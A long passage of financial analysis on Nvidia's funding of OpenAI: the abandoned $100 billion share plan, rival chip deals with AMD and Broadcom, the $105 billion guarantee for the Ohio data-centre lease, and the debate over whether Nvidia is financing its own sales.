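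These come to nearly 19 gigawatts. If every supplier delivered in full, Nvidia's 12 gigawatts would be about 39% of OpenAI's total, and 16 gigawatts would be about 46%. In February 2026, by contrast, Nvidia hardware ran the vast majority of OpenAI's inference.

OpenAI is unlikely to build all 31 gigawatts on schedule. Huang once estimated that a complete data centre would cost $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, which would put the total above $1.5 trillion. The announced deals in effect compete for money that OpenAI has mostly not raised yet, and the suppliers that can arrange financing are more likely to see their share built.

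Broadcom seems to have reached the same conclusion. In October 2026 it was trying to raise more than $50 billion for the chips it is developing with OpenAI, and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were in early talks to take part, according to 新浪网's *博通为OpenAI定制芯片研发寻求逾500亿美元融资* (2026). At Nvidia's Vera Rubin prices, $50 billion would pay for a little more than one gigawatt of chips. Broadcom's chips should be cheaper, but the sum is still small for a ten-gigawatt plan.

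OpenAI has a strong reason to want its own chip. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter it reported in November, so about $30 billion of the $40 billion it charges for a gigawatt is left after the cost of making the hardware. OpenAI can keep some of that by designing its own chip, but it has to pay for the design and for Broadcom's margin.

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a chip partnership with another supplier, Samsung. Investors sold Broadcom's shares on the news, but *OpenAI Picked Broadcom for Its First Custom AI Chip* (Ehsan, 2026) questioned whether Samsung had taken any of Broadcom's work.

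AMD's chips are closer to arriving. By July its Helios servers were in full production, the first were due to ship by the end of September, and OpenAI planned to install them at scale from late 2026 through 2027, according to The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026). On 16 November the AI cloud company TensorWave announced it would supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD capacity for six years.

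TensorWave said its 457 megawatts were roughly 8% of AMD's six gigawatts, though the companies have not disclosed whether they formally count towards that total. Nexithon Technologies' *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan* (2026) points out that TensorWave has only 35 megawatts installed. It would have to grow about thirteenfold by early 2028, and the first megawatt for OpenAI is not due until 2027. So AMD's first full gigawatt, also planned for the second half of 2026, may be late too.

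### AMD pays in its own shares

Nvidia gives OpenAI cash and receives OpenAI shares. In October 2025, AMD agreed to something close to the reverse, granting OpenAI a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. OpenAI can buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, at one cent each, or $1.6 million in total.

OpenAI earns the right to buy the shares in stages. It gets the first block when it deploys the first gigawatt, and later blocks as its purchases grow towards six gigawatts. AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, up to $600 for the last block. If AMD's shares were worth $200 each, the sixth of the warrant that matches one gigawatt would be worth about $5.3 billion. OpenAI could sell those shares to help pay for its chips.

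The warrant is in effect a discount at the expense of AMD's shareholders, because new shares dilute their holdings. AMD loses little if OpenAI stops buying, because OpenAI then stops earning shares. No similar protection has been announced for Nvidia's $30 billion, but Nvidia got a stake in OpenAI for its money, while AMD gets only the sales.

AMD secured better terms from Anthropic nine months later, when it agreed to buy shares in its customer. *AMD is investing $5 billion in Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the investment came with an order for two gigawatts, the first of which ships in the first half of 2027. AMD may no longer have needed to give away equity to show that a leading lab would use its chips, or Anthropic, which had plenty of cash, may have preferred an investor.

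### Who needs whom

OpenAI had plans for nearly 19 gigawatts from other suppliers, which should have weakened Nvidia's position because OpenAI could threaten to move its business. To win OpenAI's orders, AMD offered it the chance to earn up to about a tenth of AMD's shares. Altman was still conciliatory when Nvidia's smaller investment took shape in February, saying he hoped OpenAI would remain a "gigantic customer" of Nvidia.

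But the threat works only if Nvidia would struggle to sell the chips to someone else, and in 2026 it could not make enough to meet demand. In August Huang told analysts that supply limited Nvidia's forecast of 70% growth for its next financial year and that demand was much higher. Nvidia has since raised the forecast to about 75%. If OpenAI gave up a gigawatt of chips, another buyer would probably take them within weeks.

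Nvidia also depends less on OpenAI than it did. In its August results, Nvidia (2026) wrote that a year earlier "one lab alone was driving the buildout", and that several frontier labs were now expanding at once. That one lab was presumably OpenAI. Spread evenly from August 2026 to the end of 2030, $600 billion would be nearly $140 billion a year, or about 30% of Nvidia's revenue at its latest quarterly rate. That is a lot from one customer, but the share will fall if Nvidia grows as it expects.

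Nvidia's pricing also suggests that it isn't worried about losing its largest customers. Memory chips have become much more expensive, and Nvidia plans to change its prices early in 2027 to stabilize its margins. If it were worried, it would be more likely to absorb the cost.

This may help explain why Nvidia could drop the $100 billion investment. In September 2025 it was offering money to secure orders from OpenAI, which dominated demand. By the following summer it had commitments or plans for more than ten gigawatts from OpenAI, for less than a third of that investment, and other buyers were waiting. AMD and Broadcom still matter for the years after 2028, when chips may be less scarce and OpenAI's own designs may be ready. The Ohio arrangement covers those years. Nvidia will support some of OpenAI's lease and power payments there for 20 years, and the site will use only Nvidia's chips.

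## The guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio data centre

On 17 August 2026, a little over five months after Huang said the $100 billion investment would probably not happen, Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for a data centre campus that OpenAI will rent in southern Ohio. Nvidia pays only if OpenAI fails to pay. It receives no OpenAI shares in return, but the first half of the campus will run on Nvidia's chips.

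Nvidia (2026) announced the deal with SB Energy, a SoftBank-owned developer of data centres and power plants. SB Energy will build, own and operate the PORTS-Pike campus, and OpenAI will lease it for 20 years. The site includes a decommissioned uranium enrichment plant. SB Energy and SoftBank plan at least 10 gigawatts of new generation there, enough for 8 IT-gigawatts of computing. Natural gas will supply at least 9.2 of the 10 gigawatts, according to Universal Asset Owners' *NVIDIA capped it at $105bn. The power is 92% gas* (2026). Nvidia's guarantee applies to the first 4.25 IT-gigawatts.

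The first 800 megawatts, due in 2028, will rely largely on existing grid equipment. The remaining capacity needs new power plants, transmission lines, permits and financing, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings*.

SB Energy will have to borrow for the project, and lenders want to know whether the tenant can pay rent for 20 years. Futurum's *NVIDIA’s Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI’s Ohio Data Center* argues that banks already know how to lend against land, buildings and grid connections, but that the tenant makes lending difficult. OpenAI, the tenant, loses money and has no investment-grade credit rating. Nvidia's guarantee lets lenders rely partly on Nvidia's credit instead.

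Nvidia signed the guarantee before SB Energy had arranged the loans. According to a Reuters report carried by Euronext, people familiar with the project said the partners would first decide how much equity to contribute, possibly including money from an SB Energy IPO, and then borrow the rest through project loans and perhaps bonds. The guarantee addresses a weakness of the September 2025 plan, under which most of Nvidia's money would have reached OpenAI only after each data centre had opened. Lenders can take a guarantee into account before construction starts, even if it takes effect later.

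### When Nvidia would have to pay

Nvidia described the terms in a Form 8-K, which American companies use to report important events, and again in its next quarterly report. State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) goes through the 8-K clause by clause. Together with the other accounts, it gives this sequence:

1. SB Energy finishes one phase of the campus and OpenAI's lease on it begins. Nvidia's guarantee for that phase then takes effect.
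2. OpenAI pays its rent, and the amount Nvidia guarantees falls over the 20 years of the lease.
3. If OpenAI becomes insolvent and defaults on the lease, or simply fails to pay, Nvidia's obligation begins.
4. Nvidia chooses what happens next. It can take over the lease, require SB Energy to look for a new tenant, start a sale, let the lease end, or wait for up to a year while paying certain project costs.
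5. SB Energy tries to relet the site at the same price and, if that fails, to sell it.
6. Nvidia pays the difference between a guaranteed minimum value and whatever the new lease or sale brings in.
7. OpenAI owes Nvidia everything that Nvidia has paid.

Nvidia wrote in its quarterly report that it expected to complete the first of nine phases in its 2029 financial year, which begins in early 2028. In its post about the deal, it said it expected the guarantee to take effect in stages between 2028 and 2030. Nvidia therefore has nothing to pay under it before 2028, and its maximum exposure will build up over about two years.

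Until a phase is ready, the risk stays with SB Energy and whoever finances it. If construction runs late or costs too much, or if the gas plants never get their permits, Nvidia owes nothing under the guarantee. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA, SB Energy Partner for 8 GW AI Data Center Campus* notes that the landlord has to meet "ready-for-service requirements" first.

SB Energy has less reason to hold out for a good price if someone else will make up the shortfall, and the choice in step 4 protects Nvidia against that. The one-year wait would be useful if OpenAI had a temporary problem, such as a funding round that closed late. Taking over the lease would make more sense if Nvidia already had another tenant in mind.

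Each guarantee ends 20 years after its lease begins. It ends sooner if OpenAI terminates the lease under the lease's terms or achieves "a satisfactory credit rating", or if certain other customary events occur. State of AI calls the guarantee a substitute credit rating, which seems fair, since Nvidia's obligation ends when OpenAI has a good enough rating of its own.

The 8-K did not define "satisfactory". Cash from an IPO would help OpenAI's credit, but its losses are so large that it is unlikely to earn an investment-grade rating before the first lease begins.

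### A default in round numbers

Suppose Nvidia has guaranteed a minimum value of 100 for one phase. OpenAI becomes insolvent and stops paying rent. SB Energy can't find a tenant at the old price, so it sells the site for 70:

100 − 70 = 30

Nvidia pays SB Energy 30 and then has a claim of 30 against OpenAI. But OpenAI is insolvent, so Nvidia has to join OpenAI's other creditors. If they recover 20 cents on the dollar, Nvidia gets back 6 and loses 24.

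If OpenAI defaults ten years later, the guaranteed value might have fallen to 60, and a sale at 70 would leave Nvidia owing nothing. Most of Nvidia's risk is in the early years of each lease, when OpenAI has paid little of the rent and the guarantee is near its maximum.

OpenAI's promise to repay Nvidia is worth least if OpenAI becomes insolvent, which is also when Nvidia's bill is likely to be largest. State of AI argues that the promise falls due only when OpenAI cannot keep it. This is nearly right, but a missed payment also triggers the guarantee, and a solvent company can miss a payment because it is short of cash for a few months or in a dispute with its landlord. Nvidia could then expect its money back. The promise also discourages OpenAI from walking away from the lease when it could afford to pay.

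State of AI also asked whether the $105 billion cap applies before or after subtracting what SB Energy recovers by reletting or selling the site. If the guaranteed values came to $150 billion and SB Energy recovered $45 billion, the shortfall would be $105 billion. Nvidia would owe all of that if the cap applied to the final payment, but only $60 billion if it applied to the guaranteed values.

The 8-K caps Nvidia's "aggregate payment obligation", which suggests that the cap applies to the final payment. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap*, a summary of the contract that Nvidia later filed, also describes a limit on Nvidia's total liability. The higher figure is therefore the safer assumption.

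### Rent or buildings

Nvidia appears to have guaranteed both some of the rent and the value of the buildings. Its post describes support for "defined portions of lease and power payments, along with a specified residual-value commitment". Press accounts differ. The Next Web says that Nvidia is backing the buildings' value and not the rent, and compares the deal to a car lease in which someone promises that the car will still be worth a set amount. State of AI's headline says that Nvidia is guaranteeing the rent.

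The filings suggest that the guarantee covers something closer to the rent than to the value of the buildings. Nvidia wrote in its quarterly report that its guarantees "are limited to defined portions of lease and power payments", and made no separate promise about the buildings. In the 8-K, it guarantees the minimum value "of a lease", which according to The Energy Mag consists of data centre, power and transmission costs. If the guarantee covered only buildings, it would not include the costs of OpenAI's power contract or the new transmission lines.

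How the guarantee ends also weakens the car-lease comparison. Nvidia pays only after OpenAI has defaulted. If OpenAI leaves after 20 years, or earlier under the terms of its lease, Nvidia owes nothing, however little the buildings are worth. A guarantee on a leased car, by contrast, matters most when the lease ends and the driver returns the car.

The size of the cap suggests that Nvidia is backing more than the buildings. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Huang said that a gigawatt of data centre now costs about $60 billion, of which about $40 billion can go to Nvidia. That leaves $20 billion per gigawatt for everything else, or $85 billion for 4.25 gigawatts, which is $20 billion less than the cap. The comparison is rough, and Ohio may well cost more than average because SB Energy has to build power plants too.

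The Next Web is nevertheless right about how the payment works. Unless Nvidia takes over the lease, it pays the shortfall that remains after SB Energy has tried to find another tenant or a buyer, rather than OpenAI's rent each month. The "residual-value commitment" in Nvidia's post is probably this calculation, not a second promise. If so, Nvidia guarantees part of what OpenAI owes for the site and its power, minus what the site can earn without OpenAI.

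The guarantee does not cover the chips. OpenAI, or whoever finances the chips for it, has to find that money separately.

### Finding another tenant

Nvidia's loss in a default would depend mostly on whether another company wanted the campus. Nvidia argues that many would, and that a cloud company or another lab could move in, because its chips run nearly every kind of AI model and developers everywhere already use CUDA, its programming platform. Kress, then finance chief, made the same argument to analysts on 26 August and said, "our risk is limited."

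State of AI objects that Nvidia would need this new tenant just after OpenAI had failed, when demand from other labs might also be falling and lenders would be more cautious. Nobody has ever had to relet a purpose-built AI campus of several gigawatts, so there is no precedent for estimating the price.

Both arguments depend on why OpenAI fails. If it loses its customers to Anthropic and Google while demand for AI keeps growing, a finished site with its own power supply would be valuable, and SB Energy might relet it for more than OpenAI was paying. If customers instead spend much less on AI than expected, there would be empty data centres elsewhere, many of them closer to large cities than Pike County is.

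In the second case, Nvidia would be paying under the guarantee while its chip sales were falling and its OpenAI shares were losing value. Nvidia had $96 billion of revenue in the quarter before it signed the guarantee, so a $105 billion bill is manageable at that level of sales, but it would be much harder to pay if demand for its chips collapsed.

The nine phases make it a little easier to find new tenants. They average about 470 megawatts each, so SB Energy could look for several medium-sized tenants instead of one very large one. But if OpenAI became insolvent after 2030, all nine phases would probably need new tenants at once.

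### What Nvidia gets

State of AI asked what Nvidia had received for its promise, because neocloud companies had given it warrants in return for earlier and much smaller guarantees. Nvidia wrote in its quarterly report that, "in exchange for the guarantees", the site will host only Nvidia's AI infrastructure, "subject to limited exceptions", which it did not explain.

Nvidia also has an option to guarantee the rest of the campus, which it puts at 3.75 gigawatts in some documents and 3.8 in others. OpenAI will be the customer for all eight gigawatts whether or not Nvidia uses the option. If Nvidia doesn't, OpenAI may be able to fill the second half with other chips, including those it is designing itself. Nvidia can decide later, when it knows more about those chips and about OpenAI's finances.

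Nvidia expects $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue from each generation of systems in the first half of the campus. At gross margins of a little under 75%, that would leave roughly $110 billion to $150 billion after the cost of making the hardware. One full generation could therefore earn Nvidia at least as much as the whole guarantee could cost it, and OpenAI might replace the systems several times in 20 years.

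That comparison makes the deal look better than it is, because Nvidia would probably have made some of those sales anyway. But Kress expected the shortage of its chips to last at least through the company's 2028 financial year, which ends in January 2028, and the first phase in Ohio opens after that. By then Nvidia may have to compete harder for orders, and a site that has to use its chips will be worth more to it.

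Nvidia also agreed to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy. *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (Rooprai and Bautzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI and SoftBank had invested $1 billion some months earlier. The Next Web cites a report in The Information that Nvidia was considering investing as much as $3 billion, half on signing and half when SB Energy listed its shares. The agreed $1.5 billion matches the first half.

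This makes Nvidia a part-owner of both the landlord, SB Energy, and the tenant, OpenAI. Its stake in SB Energy gains a little if the campus is profitable. But that stake is small next to the guarantee, and it would probably lose value too if OpenAI defaulted.

### From $250 billion to $105 billion

The first version of the guarantee was much larger. In late July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia was discussing a guarantee of about $250 billion for the whole campus. *OpenAI Seeks $250 Billion NVIDIA Guarantee For Ohio Data Center* (Lilly, 2026) put the total construction cost at $500 billion. Nvidia was also considering up to $350 billion of financing for the chips, according to *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026).

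Nvidia's shares fell 5% on the news. At about $210 a share, roughly the average price Nvidia paid to buy back its own shares that quarter, a 5% fall takes about $250 billion off the company's value. That is as much as the guarantee could have cost in the worst case, which was far from certain. Investors probably also worried that Nvidia's largest customers could not pay for its chips without its help, as the plan implied. The price of insuring against a default by Nvidia itself also reached a record in July.

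On 10 August, Nvidia announced preliminary agreements with six large investment firms to raise more than $500 billion from other investors for AI infrastructure. That would take some of the burden off Nvidia, but its shares fell another 2.9% that day. On 14 August, the Journal reported that Nvidia had cut the guarantee to less than $120 billion after investors raised concerns. Three days later, the companies signed a guarantee of $105 billion.

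Fortune (2026) emphasised that this was $145 billion below the figure first reported. Most of the difference comes from covering less of the campus. If $250 billion was for all 8 IT-gigawatts, the same terms would have cost this much for the first 4.25:

250 × 4.25 ÷ 8 ≈ $133 billion

About $117 billion of the cut came from leaving out the second half of the site, and only about $28 billion came from better terms on the first half. The cap applies only to Nvidia's "initial commitment". If Nvidia used its option to guarantee the other 3.75 gigawatts at the same rate, it would add about $93 billion, for a total of almost $200 billion. Nvidia doesn't have to do this, which is an improvement on the July version, but investors who disliked the $250 billion figure may have to consider a similar amount again.

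The final announcement of a smaller guarantee did not seem to alarm investors. Nvidia's shares rose by almost half a percent on 17 August, according to a report on Webull. State of AI's description of a "relief rally" seems to overstate the reaction, because that is an ordinary day's movement for Nvidia and investors had known since the previous Friday that the figure would be below $120 billion.

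### Against $10 billion a gigawatt

Under the September 2025 plan, Nvidia was to buy an average of $10 billion of OpenAI shares for each gigawatt. The Ohio guarantee is much larger for its size:

105 ÷ 4.25 ≈ $24.7 billion per gigawatt

The total is also slightly more than the old $100 billion, for less than half the capacity. The two sums measure different things, so the comparison doesn't show that Nvidia has become far more generous to OpenAI since March.

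The $10 billion would have been cash, which Nvidia would have paid if everything went well. The $24.7 billion is the most that Nvidia could lose if OpenAI defaulted at the worst time and SB Energy recovered far less than the guaranteed value. If OpenAI pays its rent for 20 years, or earns a good credit rating sooner, Nvidia will never pay anything. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an early default, and that a new tenant or buyer would cover 60% of the guaranteed value. If that value is also $24.7 billion per gigawatt, Nvidia's expected cost is:

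0.2 × 0.4 × 24.7 ≈ $2 billion per gigawatt

These odds are invented, and nobody outside the companies knows the schedule of guaranteed values. More pessimistic assumptions could easily double the result, but it would still be well below $10 billion.

Even this comparison overstates the cost of buying shares. Someone who pays a fair price of $10 billion for shares still owns $10 billion worth of them, and they may rise in value. If OpenAI becomes ten times as valuable, the guarantee gives Nvidia no share of that gain. Nvidia only avoids having to pay out and earns money from any chips it sells. Huang seemed to recognise the difference. Nine days after the Ohio deal, he told analysts that his "only regret" about investing in the labs was that he "didn't invest more and sooner".

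If OpenAI failed, Nvidia could lose more under the guarantee than under the old plan. Under the old plan, it would have lost $10 billion per gigawatt if OpenAI's shares had become worthless. In Ohio it could lose more than twice that, on top of its $30 billion of OpenAI shares. It would also be exposed for up to 20 years, though the amount would fall over time, and it could not sell the guarantee as it could sell shares.

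The guarantee is less flexible than cash for OpenAI, which cannot spend it on salaries or another supplier's chips. But OpenAI does not have to issue shares in return. It benefits mainly by getting a place to put its computers, probably at a lower rent than SB Energy's lenders would otherwise have required.

The arrangement also avoids the obstacle Huang named in March, OpenAI's IPO. Nvidia can guarantee a listed company's lease as easily as a private one's, and the Ohio guarantee continues through an IPO unless OpenAI's credit rating improves enough to end it. Nvidia can therefore support OpenAI's expansion on a similar scale without buying the shares.

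### Google's support for Anthropic

Google also lent its credit to an AI lab, Anthropic, in July, according to The Next Web, which doesn't give the sum or the terms. Like Nvidia with OpenAI, Google supplies chips to Anthropic and owns shares in it.

As a guarantor, Google could probably use at least part of a data centre that Anthropic gave up, because it runs a cloud business and large services of its own. Nvidia does not own a cloud, as Kress reminded analysts in August. It could take over OpenAI's lease in Ohio, but it would need to find customers for most of the space. Anthropic is also less likely than OpenAI to default, because it has large cash reserves.

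On the August call, Kress said Nvidia would also provide "selective credit enhancement" for nearly two gigawatts of computing at another frontier lab, which she did not name. She said the lab had secured substantial Nvidia capacity without such help, so in this case Nvidia was adding to what the customer could already finance itself.

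## Is Nvidia paying for its own sales?

Nvidia is paying for some of its own sales, but a smaller share than the phrase "circular financing" suggests. Its investments cover a fraction of what OpenAI spends, and OpenAI's customers, other investors and lenders cover the rest. A more serious concern is how many of Nvidia's sales would disappear if those investors and lenders lost confidence.

Suppliers in many industries use vendor financing, which means helping customers pay by lending to them, investing in them or guaranteeing their debts. A few days after Nvidia announced the $100 billion plan, Fortune (2025) called it by far the largest of a series of deals in which Nvidia had invested in or lent money to its customers.

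### One dollar around the loop

Suppose Nvidia pays OpenAI one dollar for new shares. OpenAI rents computing from a cloud company, and the cloud company buys chips from Nvidia. Some of the dollar leaks out at each step:

1. OpenAI pays its staff and other bills and spends the rest on computing. Kress said on Nvidia's August call that roughly 70% of venture capital invested in AI goes on compute. At that rate, OpenAI spends 70 cents.
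2. Some of that computing runs on chips from AMD, Cerebras or Amazon. If Nvidia systems get 80% of it, 56 cents remain.
3. The cloud company has to pay for electricity, staff and interest, and it wants a profit. If three-quarters of its income goes towards the cost of its data centres, 42 cents remain.
4. Nvidia receives about $40 billion of the $60 billion that a gigawatt now costs, by Huang's figures. Two-thirds of 42 cents is 28 cents.

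The percentages in steps 2 and 3 are guesses, but under most reasonable guesses Nvidia gets back well under half of its dollar. It then spends about 7 of the 28 cents on making the chips.

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said of the September 2025 plan that "most of the money will go back to Nvidia". That was more plausible then, because OpenAI was going to buy chips directly from Nvidia, so any of the money it spent on them would have gone back in full.

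A dollar that Nvidia invests in OpenAI may also never return to Nvidia through chip sales. OpenAI can keep it in the bank. A cloud company with unused capacity can rent it to OpenAI without ordering more chips, or use the rent to repay its debts.

In practice the steps rarely happen in this order. A cloud company usually buys the chips first, often with borrowed money, and collects rent from OpenAI over several years, so Nvidia may record a sale long before any of its investment comes back. The investment can affect sales earlier, because a better-funded OpenAI's promise to pay rent is more credible, and the cloud company can borrow more against it. One dollar from Nvidia may therefore help bring about several dollars of chip sales, even if only 28 cents of it ever returns.

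Nvidia has sometimes invested in both a company that buys its chips and that company's customer. In November 2025 it held $3.3 billion of shares in CoreWeave, which buys Nvidia's chips and rents computing capacity to OpenAI (Gerut, 2025, *Jensen Huang pours cold water on an AI bubble*).

### The arithmetic for one gigawatt

By Nvidia's estimate for the Ohio site, the chips for one gigawatt cost about $35 billion to $47 billion. The September 2025 plan would have provided an average of $10 billion towards that:

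10 ÷ 47 ≈ 21%

10 ÷ 35.3 ≈ 28%

An instalment would have covered between a fifth and a little over a quarter of the cost of the chips, leaving OpenAI and its partners to find the other $25 billion to $37 billion. They would also have needed money for land, power and buildings, which Futurum puts at roughly $10 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt.

The investment looks generous until one considers Nvidia's profit margin. With a gross margin of about 75%, Nvidia spends roughly $9 billion to $12 billion to make the hardware for one gigawatt. If its OpenAI shares later became worthless, its position would be:

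35.3 − 8.8 − 10 = $16.5 billion

47.1 − 11.8 − 10 = $25.3 billion

Nvidia would still gain at least $16 billion per gigawatt, before its running costs and taxes. In that case the $10 billion would have worked like a discount of 21% to 28% on the chips. If the shares kept their value, Nvidia would have given no discount at all.

Nvidia makes this profit only if somebody else pays the rest of the bill. If Nvidia supplied all the money itself, it would be swapping chips for OpenAI shares.

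### Revenue, assets and discounts

Nvidia records the price of its chips as revenue when a cloud company takes delivery of them, but it records no expense when it buys shares in OpenAI, because it has exchanged cash for another asset. The shares go on its balance sheet under "non-marketable securities", the line for stakes in private companies. That line rose from $22.3 billion to $43.4 billion in the three months to April 2026, according to Nvidia's quarterly filing. If the shares lose value, Nvidia has to record a loss, but the loss doesn't reduce the revenue it has already reported.

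This treatment would be easy to abuse. A company could sell a customer $100 of goods, pay the customer $20 for something worthless, and report $100 of revenue when it had in effect charged $80. Under American accounting rules on "consideration payable to a customer", a seller that pays its customer must subtract the payment from revenue unless it gets something distinct in return. If it gets something distinct but pays more than fair value, it must subtract the excess.

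If Nvidia pays a customer $10 billion for shares worth $10 billion, it subtracts nothing from its revenue. If the shares are worth only $8 billion, Nvidia has in effect given the customer $2 billion, and it must report $2 billion less revenue.

The main test is therefore the price Nvidia paid for its OpenAI shares, and in February 2026 it paid the same price as the other investors. Some of them, such as Amazon, also sell computing to OpenAI and had their own reasons to pay a generous price. But the fund managers and venture capital firms that joined the round in March had no chips to sell, and they accepted the same price. Nvidia also bought its Anthropic shares in November at the price stock market investors paid, so neither purchase looks like a hidden discount.

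AMD has to account for its OpenAI deal differently from Nvidia because it gets no shares or other asset in return for its warrant. Under the same rules, AMD must subtract the warrant's value from its OpenAI revenue. Nvidia and AMD can therefore give a customer similar help but report quite different sales.

The cloud companies complicate Nvidia's position because they buy the chips and OpenAI only rents them. The accounting rules on payments to customers also cover payments a seller makes to its customer's own customers, if they buy the seller's products. Whether renting time on a chip counts as buying the product is a matter of judgement, but Nvidia would have little to subtract from its revenue either way if it paid a fair price for OpenAI's shares.

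The Ohio guarantee is harder to classify, because Nvidia gave it in exchange for exclusive use of its hardware. The guarantee has value even if Nvidia never pays out. If Nvidia's auditors treat that value as a concession to a customer, they could require Nvidia to subtract it from chip revenue. On the invented odds used earlier, the guarantee costs Nvidia about $2 billion per gigawatt, or around 5% of the chip sales, so the reduction would be small.

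### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can use Nvidia's published figures to estimate how much it invests in its customers, but they can't trace how those customers spend the money. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia sold $60.1 billion of data centre products to the largest cloud companies and $47.5 billion to everyone else, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

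Those figures divide sales by buyer, so Microsoft's purchases count towards the first figure whether it uses the chips for its own products or rents them to OpenAI. CoreWeave's purchases for OpenAI count towards the second. Nobody outside the companies can work out how many of Nvidia's chips OpenAI uses. Nvidia must disclose when a single customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, but it doesn't have to name the customer, and its direct buyers are often server manufacturers.

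Accounts receivable, the money customers owe for goods they have already received, are a little more informative, because a supplier that lets its customers pay later is lending to them. Nvidia's receivables reached $63.1 billion in July 2026, according to opencapital.sh, and the average time to collect them rose from 45 days to 60.

Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist, noted in *NVIDIA's $108b Quarter* that the collection time had stayed between 43 and 46 days for the previous eight quarters. He warned that a further rise would suggest Nvidia was lending to buyers who could not pay for their own growth. He also compared an 18% rise in revenue over the quarter with a 64% rise in receivables. This comparison is unfair to Nvidia because the 64% is the increase since January. Receivables rose 55% over the quarter, from $40.7 billion in April.

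Even the smaller increase is large, since customers would have owed Nvidia about $16 billion less in July if they had still been paying in 45 days. Kress attributed the change to longer payment terms for "certain investment-grade customers" that had placed large orders for delivery over several quarters. Those would be companies such as Amazon, not OpenAI. If she is right, the extra credit is weak evidence about the labs' ability to pay.

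Some of the risk has also moved where Nvidia's shareholders cannot see it. Hong (2026), in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*, reports that Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) staff concluded in July guidance that certain data centre debt falls outside a rule requiring whoever packages loans for investors to keep part of the risk. This makes it easier to raise money for AI data centres from pension funds and insurers, and harder to find out who would bear the losses.

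The SEC is also investigating Nvidia's accounting, though its precise focus is unclear, according to Estrada's *With Jensen Huang back as CEO, Nvidia’s SEC probe puts CFO Colette* (2026). (Nvidia reinstated Huang as chief executive on 23 November, eleven days after he resigned.) The inquiry is at an early stage and could end without charges, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*. It may concern something other than circular financing, such as how Nvidia reported its sales in Singapore, so it is not yet evidence for or against that argument.

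### What the critics allege

Nvidia's critics make different accusations, the most extreme of which came in November 2025 from Shanaka Anslem Perera, a Substack newsletter writer who claimed to have detected a $610 billion fraud. Nvidia responded to Perera's article and the investor Michael Burry in a seven-page memo to Wall Street analysts, according to Where's Your Ed At's *NVIDIA Isn't Enron*. It denied using vendor financing or resembling Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Burry and Jim Chanos, who are both known for short selling, or betting that a share price will fall, were not persuaded, Yahoo Finance's *Nvidia Says It Isn't Using 'Circular Financing' Schemes* reported.

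Burry's charge is milder than Perera's. "I am not claiming Nvidia is Enron," he wrote. "It is clearly Cisco." Cisco sold the routers that carried internet traffic in the 1990s, and its products and customers were real. Its shares rose 3,800% between 1995 and 2000 and then lost 78% of their value, according to *Nvidia's Latest $2 Billion Deal*. Burry worries that Nvidia's customers, like Cisco's, are building more than they will need.

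In June 2026 Michael Burry turned to a deal that supplied 100,000 chips to Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. The buyer was a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to own certain assets and borrow against them. *Michael Burry Says NVIDIA Is Putting your Pension At Risk* (Jander, 2026) reports that an offshore insurance company took on much of the risk. Burry argued that retirees might end up bearing the losses.

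Kathryn Harrigan, who teaches corporate strategy at Columbia Business School, made the narrower argument to Estrada that when Nvidia helps its customers pay, outsiders find it harder to judge how many chips those customers would have bought without the help. This would be true even if all of Nvidia's investments turned out well.

Others worry about the wider economy. Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) reported fears that such deals could create risks for the whole financial system, and DW's *AI ecosystem's 'circular' investment* (2026) described a possible domino effect. The Bank of England's Financial Stability Report of December 2025 warned that the growing links among AI companies, and between them and their lenders, could worsen the losses from a fall in share prices.

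Kress seems to have had doubts too. According to reports that Estrada cites, she asked colleagues in the spring of 2026 how Nvidia chose the AI startups whose loans it backed and how it valued its guarantees. She publicly defended the policy that August.

### Nvidia's replies, against the figures

When Nvidia announced the Ohio guarantee, it asked, "Is this circular financing?" and answered, "No. OpenAI will pay the lease." This is right about the lease, because OpenAI will pay rent to its landlord, SB Energy, and none of that money has to come back to Nvidia. But the answer leaves out where OpenAI will get the money, and Nvidia needed to offer a guarantee only because lenders were unsure that OpenAI would have it.

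Nvidia's second reply is that demand is real. On its November 2025 call, Kress pointed out that OpenAI had 800 million weekly users and that Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $1 billion to $7 billion in about ten months. In August 2026 she said that every cloud company Nvidia supplied was using its chips to full capacity, which would be unusual if those companies had bought the chips only to return a favour.

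Real users do not necessarily pay enough, however. OpenAI expects $35 billion of revenue in 2026 and could use up another $45 billion of cash, which implies spending of about $80 billion. Its customers would then be paying for about 44% of what it spends, and investors for most of the rest. If its forecasts for 2027 are right, the customers' share will rise to about 72%:

105 ÷ (105 + 40) ≈ 72%

Much of the money OpenAI raises from investors also comes from its suppliers. If every investor pays on schedule, OpenAI will have taken in about $168 billion in 2026, made up of its revenue, the $122 billion round and the $11 billion it raised in the autumn. Nvidia's $30 billion is 18% of that, and Amazon's $50 billion brings the two suppliers' share to 48%. Nvidia can fairly say that it provides less than a fifth of OpenAI's money, but a much larger share is circular, meaning that it comes from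 companies OpenAI buys from.

Kress gave other evidence in August that supports the critics as much as it supports Nvidia. She told analysts that venture capital funding for AI had exceeded $400 billion in the first half of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic raised $217 billion in new commitments in those months, so if the total includes those rounds in full, the two labs account for more than half of it. The figure also measures how much investors are putting into AI rather than what anyone pays to use it.

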